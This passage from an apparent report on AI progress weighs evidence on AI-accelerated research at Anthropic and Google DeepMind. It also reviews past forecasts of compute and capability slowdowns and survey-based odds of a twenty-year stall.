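In the lower two rows, spending grows only as fast as the economy and chips improve by only 10% a year. AI progress would then stall if experiments were the bottleneck. If AI effort could replace experiments, progress would still be very slow, but above a tenth of the recent pace.

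The table describes steady growth, which might take a decade or more to arrive, and assumes that φ and λ add up to less than 1. If their sum is above 1 and AI effort can replace experiments, algorithms would improve faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu cite a 2024 survey by Erdil and others that found this possible, though the evidence was mixed. If σ is below 1, such an acceleration would require φ alone to be above 1, in which case a constant number of human researchers could also have produced it. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

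A 2025 forecast by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker also ties progress closely to compute. In their model, spending on compute drives improvements in algorithms, so the length of the tasks AI can complete grows in proportion to compute growth. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, they estimated that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. Their model assumes there is no self-sustaining speed-up, so it can't be used to judge whether one would happen.

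### Anthropic's speed-up in 2026

AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, but this is weak evidence about the pace of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) found that the eightfold rise fits two very different situations. AI might have made coding at least 23 times as fast, with researchers using most of the time they saved on other work that was holding them up. Or it might have sped up coding much less, and each extra piece of code was more valuable.

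METR's staff got better evidence by studying Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the present acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty.

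Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. Even if the figure were right, it would not settle whether AI effort can replace experiments. With equal weights and no extra compute for experiments, a twelvefold rise in effort would make progress 1.85 times as fast if σ is 0.5 and λ is 1, and 2.3 times as fast if σ is 2.58 and λ is 0.5. Both speedups are close to what METR found.

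The estimate could be too high, because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz acknowledges that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. Faster progress may also have causes other than AI assistance. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models.

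Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own team had some disagreements. Anthropic had been more cautious in its August risk report, saying that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that after METR's report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

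On November 10 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall pace and its expectations of future models, not observations of current ones. The statement is therefore partly a forecast, and Anthropic's business plan depends on that forecast being right. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz describes recursive self-improvement as the core of the plan.

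METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident of this. A 12-month forecast is too short to be much evidence about a stall, which would most likely begin after compute growth had slowed.

### Google's mixed message

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its research as a whole. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) says the assessment drew on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists. AI wrote over 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to correct about 88% of changes. The share of changes that agents handled completely rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. People were also still needed to choose research directions, design experiments and work out why training had gone wrong.

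DeepMind's figures are closer to METR's than the headlines suggest. DeepMind's internal index, built from 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after April 1, compared with 0.091 before. That is 1.3 times as fast, which is the low end of METR's range for Anthropic. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, so the data fit either a modest speed-up or none. The company's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, was above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more investment and compute.

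About six weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the lab's models' abilities (Mathur 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Mathur's account includes no new measurements, so the October report is still the better evidence. Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the industry was "pretty far from the end state" of self-improvement.

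### Which shortages AI could relieve

AI can relieve a shortage fastest where researchers can test ideas cheaply on a computer, as they can with data efficiency. Many of the experiments on stretching scarce text used only 200 million tokens, so AI could try thousands of variations before a developer paid for one large run. People learn from far less text than models do, which suggests that many improvements remain to be found.

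AI can also get more out of existing chips, but the published gains are small. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%, as Whitfill and Wu note. At fivefold growth a year, that equals about two days of growth. Gemini 4 Argon found changes that freed over 300 tebibytes of memory in Google's data centres, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*. That is roughly the memory of 1,100 Nvidia GB300 chips, a tiny amount for a company of Google's size. Chip design offers more, as OpenAI's work on its Jalapeño chip showed, but a better design adds no compute until the chips are made.

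Shortages of factories and power plants are the hardest for AI to relieve quickly. AI can help engineers plan them, but electrical transformers still take time to deliver, construction crews take time to train, and a chip factory takes four to five years to build. Pichai said that Google's current supply of compute reflects decisions made in 2024, and that everyone now wishes they had planned for twice as much. These delays could hold back a sudden acceleration, but twenty years gives companies time to build the factories and power plants they need.

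AI could also eventually raise the limit on spending. Erdil considers it quite plausible that AI will automate much of the economy, and that the faster growth will pay for more chips and data. If this let spending on compute grow by 10% a year instead of 3%, while chips improved by only 10% a year, compute would grow at 12% of its recent pace instead of 8%. But Erdil expects this acceleration only after AI has taken over much of the world's work, and a stall that began earlier could delay it for decades.

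## How have predictions of a stall fared, and what are the odds now?

Forecasters have often been right that one ingredient of AI progress would run short, but those who expected AI to improve more slowly have so far been wrong. Nobody has published a survey on the chance of a twenty-year stall. The closest estimate is from a spring 2026 panel, where the median expert gave a 20% chance that most of the panel would not agree before 2100 that human-level AI exists. AI could reach human level that late without stalling, so this is not the probability of a stall. The available forecasts suggest only that a stall is possible and that few forecasters expect one soon.

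### The 2022 forecast that compute growth would slow

In 2018 OpenAI researchers found that the compute used for the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 (about 11.5-fold growth a year). In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) estimated how long this could last. They calculated that training GPT-3 in 2020 would have cost at least $1.65 million at Google's cloud prices. If the trend continued, training one model would cost $13.25 billion by May 2023, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and more than US GDP by June 2026.

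Even if the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would pass US output only eleven months later, in May 2027. Chip supply was an equally hard limit, since by the end of 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and perhaps already had.

Growth in training compute had already slowed. The forum post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* counted less than one doubling of the largest training run between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. Since 2020, training compute has grown about fivefold a year. If the old trend had continued to July 2025, the largest run would have used about 4.5 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 900 times what xAI used for Grok 4. The reasoning behind the predicted slowdown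 was therefore correct, and the predicted date was, if anything, too late.

Lohn and Musser were less accurate about how much growth was still possible. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier. They cited experts who doubted that developers could spread the training of one model over many more processors. One of the largest models at the time used 4,480 chips, and by 2024 the largest training systems had about 100,000. Lohn and Musser also expected researchers to turn towards specialized systems like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, but the leading systems are still general-purpose models.

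They wrote that AI progress "will not grind to a halt" and would depend more on better methods, which have since contributed almost as much as compute. A later CSET paper, *Summary of Scaling AI*, again saw demand for the largest models slowing. In March 2024 the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) projected instead that, without a breakthrough in chips, private companies could pay for about a million times GPT-4's effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms). Growth since then fits CNAS's view better, although a millionfold increase is still far off.

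### The "wall" of November 2024

In November 2024 several news reports suggested that making models bigger no longer improved them much. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, collected the evidence. OpenAI employees had told the news site The Information that the company's new model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it might not be any better at programming. Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off.

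Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* quoted Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, who thought the "bigger is better" approach was bound to reach a limit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X, "There is no wall". People on both sides had money at stake. Altman's company depended on investors who expected progress to continue, while Sutskever's had much less funding than its rivals, so it stood to gain if people believed scale mattered less.

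The reports were right about pretraining at OpenAI, which released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. But AI progress as a whole sped up, mainly because of reasoning models. OpenAI had released the first reasoning model two months before the reports appeared.

The Obsolete Newsletter called o1 "the big caveat" to the whole story. The newsletter doubted that longer reasoning would be affordable, since o1-preview cost six times as much to use as GPT-4o, and expected AI to improve more slowly than in the previous dozen years. Its reasoning was wrong as well as its timing, because gains from one method had run short but a substitute was already on sale. Early forecasts of when training text would run out were wrong for a similar reason, and the projected date moved from 2026 to 2028.

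### Nvidia's revenue and the internet after 2000

In April 2025 Erdil used Nvidia's revenue to estimate when AI could do all the work that people can do remotely. He roughly estimated that wages for that work total about $20 trillion a year worldwide. Nvidia's revenue is a convenient measure of AI's economic importance because Nvidia publishes it every quarter and its customers include most large AI developers. If that revenue kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years.

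But since early 2023, Nvidia's annualized revenue had grown by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter. At that rate it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion. Erdil expected something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubled. His resulting forecast had a median of about 20 years for AI to automate all remote work, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

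The main precedent was the internet. Internet companies' worldwide revenue rose from less than $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, doubling every year on average. It is now less than $10 trillion. Erdil counts at most two further doublings after inflation, though revenue close to $10 trillion would mean almost three. Either way, growth fell to roughly a tenth of its earlier pace and stayed low for 25 years.

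Nvidia has not followed that path so far. Its revenue was $35.1 billion in the quarter to October 2024 and $57.0 billion a year later, according to Nvidia (2025). In the quarter to October 2026 it was $115.8 billion, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), while the constant-amount trend implied about $75 billion. Over the two years revenue grew about 1.8-fold a year, close to the 1.8- to 1.9-fold that the seven-to-eight-year forecast requires. Yearly growth rose from 62% to 103%.

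The slowdown has therefore not come as early as Erdil's trend suggested, but eighteen months is too short a time to refute the reasoning behind it. Internet revenue also doubled every year for a decade before it slowed. Nvidia's revenue is now about $460 billion a year. Five more doublings would bring it to nearly $15 trillion, which no company could earn unless AI had greatly enlarged the economy or replaced much of its labour.

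The precedent is weaker as evidence about technology. Home internet connections became many times faster after 2000, even as internet revenue grew more slowly. If Nvidia's sales slowed in the same way, developers would have less new compute each year, but the best models would stall only if improved methods also stopped making up for the shortfall.

### How much forecasters underestimated AI

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months would have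 worked well.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard math problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

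Todd made the FrontierMath forecast in August 2025, and it was higher than most. Todd also expected the score to reach 97% in 2030, but models came near that level more than three years early. Todd gives two reasons for the error. First, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts were a compromise between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd had not appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% counts as much as one from 10% to 20%.

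AI has advanced in mathematics faster than most experts predicted. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert on a later panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that experts in 2022 expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, but models reached that standard in 2025.

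Longer-term forecasts have moved in the same direction. When AI Impacts repeated its survey of AI researchers in October 2023, fourteen months after the previous one, the expected dates for AI to match human performance were one to five decades earlier, depending on the question. Forecasts that can change by decades in little over a year are weak evidence about whether AI will stall in the 2030s.

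Forecasters have predicted AI's test results less accurately than its economic effects. Most, including Todd, expected little effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. Because benchmarks favour easily checked work, their low benchmark forecasts may exaggerate how far they underestimated AI as a whole. Those forecasts also all came while training compute was still growing quickly, and one would expect forecasts to keep being too low until that growth slowed.

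### Why compute-based forecasts favour the next few years

Many forecasters assume that a milestone, such as AI that can do most office work, will take an unknown amount of compute. If they have little idea how much, they spread their probability over a wide range, giving a similar share to each tenfold increase in compute. The chance of reaching the milestone in a given year then depends on the factor by which developers increase compute that year.

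Suppose each tenfold increase in compute has a 20% chance of being the one that reaches the milestone, if earlier increases have not. After n tenfold steps, the chance of having reached it is:

1 − 0.8^n

Nesov estimates that the recent pace of growth is 3.55-fold a year. Ten years at that pace would amount to about 5.5 tenfold steps (log₁₀(3.55^10)), which gives a 71% chance. With flat budgets, Nesov's figure is 1.4-fold a year, which would amount to about 1.5 steps in ten years and lower the chance to 28%.

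If compute keeps growing 3.55-fold a year until the end of 2030 and 1.4-fold a year after that, the chance of reaching the milestone would be 39% in the first four years but only a further 25% in the next sixteen. The remaining 36% would fall after 2046. Someone can therefore expect rapid change by 2030, and a long wait if it doesn't come, without contradiction.

Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* explains why forecasters expect such a change of pace. Training compute doubled about every 20 months before the deep learning era and about every six months during it. Epoch AI expects the doubling time to become much longer than 20 months once budgets can grow only as fast as the economy.

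The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, uses a more detailed version of this approach. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe a model that sets an amount of effective compute for each milestone and projects when developers will have that much. One milestone is AI so good at programming that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. They estimate how much compute that takes by extrapolating the length of tasks AI can do, how much it speeds up engineers, or revenue.

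The 20% in the example is invented, and giving every step the same chance is a strong assumption. If today's methods lack some essential ability, the next few steps could each have almost no chance. Better algorithms would also keep increasing effective compute after spending levelled off, which would shift some of the probability from later years to earlier ones.

### What forecasters expect now

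The newest large survey comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly questions a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from April 20 to May 11, 2026. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

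The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These estimates imply about a two-thirds chance that AGI does not arrive in the next twenty years. But AGI could take that long even if progress never stalled, and the panel might disagree about whether a system met the definition.

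These experts may again have underestimated AI progress. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026, the longest software task AI could complete 80% of the time would be 3.4 hours long. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The experts also answered months before AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem.

The same survey asked how important AI would be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 70% chance that it would be at least as important as electricity, a "technology of the century". That leaves about a 30% chance that it would be no more important than a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Slow adoption could cause that outcome even if the models kept improving.

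A forecast of slow AI progress by 2030 is not necessarily a forecast of a stall. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a March 2026 study in which economists gave, on average, a 47% chance of "moderate" progress by 2030 and a 14% chance of "rapid" progress. Moderate progress meant AI that could do things such as write high-quality novels and run semi-autonomous laboratories. If the study's scenarios covered every outcome, that leaves a 39% chance of slow progress. The slow scenario in a similar 2025 survey still assumed substantial advances, so it did not describe a stall.

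The 28% figure for slow progress by 2030, often quoted from that 2025 survey, is the share of the panel that the average expert thought would choose slow progress as the closest description of 2030 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The equivalent figure for rapid progress was 23%. These figures are not probabilities, because an expert who was certain of moderate progress could still expect a quarter of colleagues to call it slow. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the original write-up had misreported these answers, and the institute corrected it.

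The earliest forecasts have moved much earlier. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. On November 10, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI would probably be able to replace all human AI researchers at a leading company in 2027. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much, and the largest single reason for them was METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic.

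Zvi Mowshowitz is more cautious in *Quickly, There's No Time*, where he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. A delay of that length would prove the shortest forecasts wrong, but it wouldn't be evidence of a stall. If someone gives a 50% chance of automation before 2028, the other 50% includes delays of a few years as well as a twenty-year halt.

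### Why the causes cannot be added or multiplied

This report describes several ways progress could slow, from the cost of chips to the supply of text. Adding their separate probabilities doesn't give the chance that at least one will occur, because that also depends on how the causes are related. Suppose there are six causes, each with a 10% chance. The sum is 60%, but the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9^6, or 47%, if the causes are independent, and only 10% if they always occur together.

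Some causes also make others less likely. If investors cut AI budgets, developers will need fewer chips, less electricity and less text, so those shortages will ease. Adding up their probabilities would therefore count much of the same slowdown several times. MIT FutureTech's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), based on 272 experts' judgments of 24 kinds of risk, similarly advises against combining the probabilities, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

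Other causes of a stall make one another worse. The Obsolete Newsletter predicted that investment would collapse if AI progress stalled, because investors are paying for expected improvements. Less investment would then slow research, which would disappoint investors again. A collapse could also hurt suppliers. Nvidia had committed to buy $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity by the end of October 2026, up from $119 billion two quarters earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Forecasters disagree about how likely a collapse is. Some of those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* consider the rush to build data centres a bubble.

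Estimating the odds of a stall by multiplying the chances of each failure is just as risky, because the failures are not all independent. Lohn and Musser had a strong case because any one of three problems (cost, chip supply or coordinating thousands of processors) could break the compute trend. A stall, by contrast, requires compute to slow and its substitutes to fail too, so multiplying the chances could give a tiny number. But many of the substitutes depend on AI that is good at research, so they could fail together.

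Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI becomes good enough at research to relieve most shortages. If it does, a shortage of text and a shortage of better algorithms each have a 5% chance of lasting for decades. If it doesn't, each has a 50% chance. The overall chance for each shortage is 23%, and multiplying 23% by 23% gives about 5% for both. The correct calculation handles the two cases separately:

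0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.5² = 10%

The chance that both shortages last is therefore about twice what simple multiplication suggests. The chance that neither lasts also rises, from 59% to 64%. These numbers are invented, but any shared remedy makes the shortages more likely to end together or last together. The most useful forecast would be the chance that methods stop improving if compute growth has already slowed, but none of these surveys collected it.
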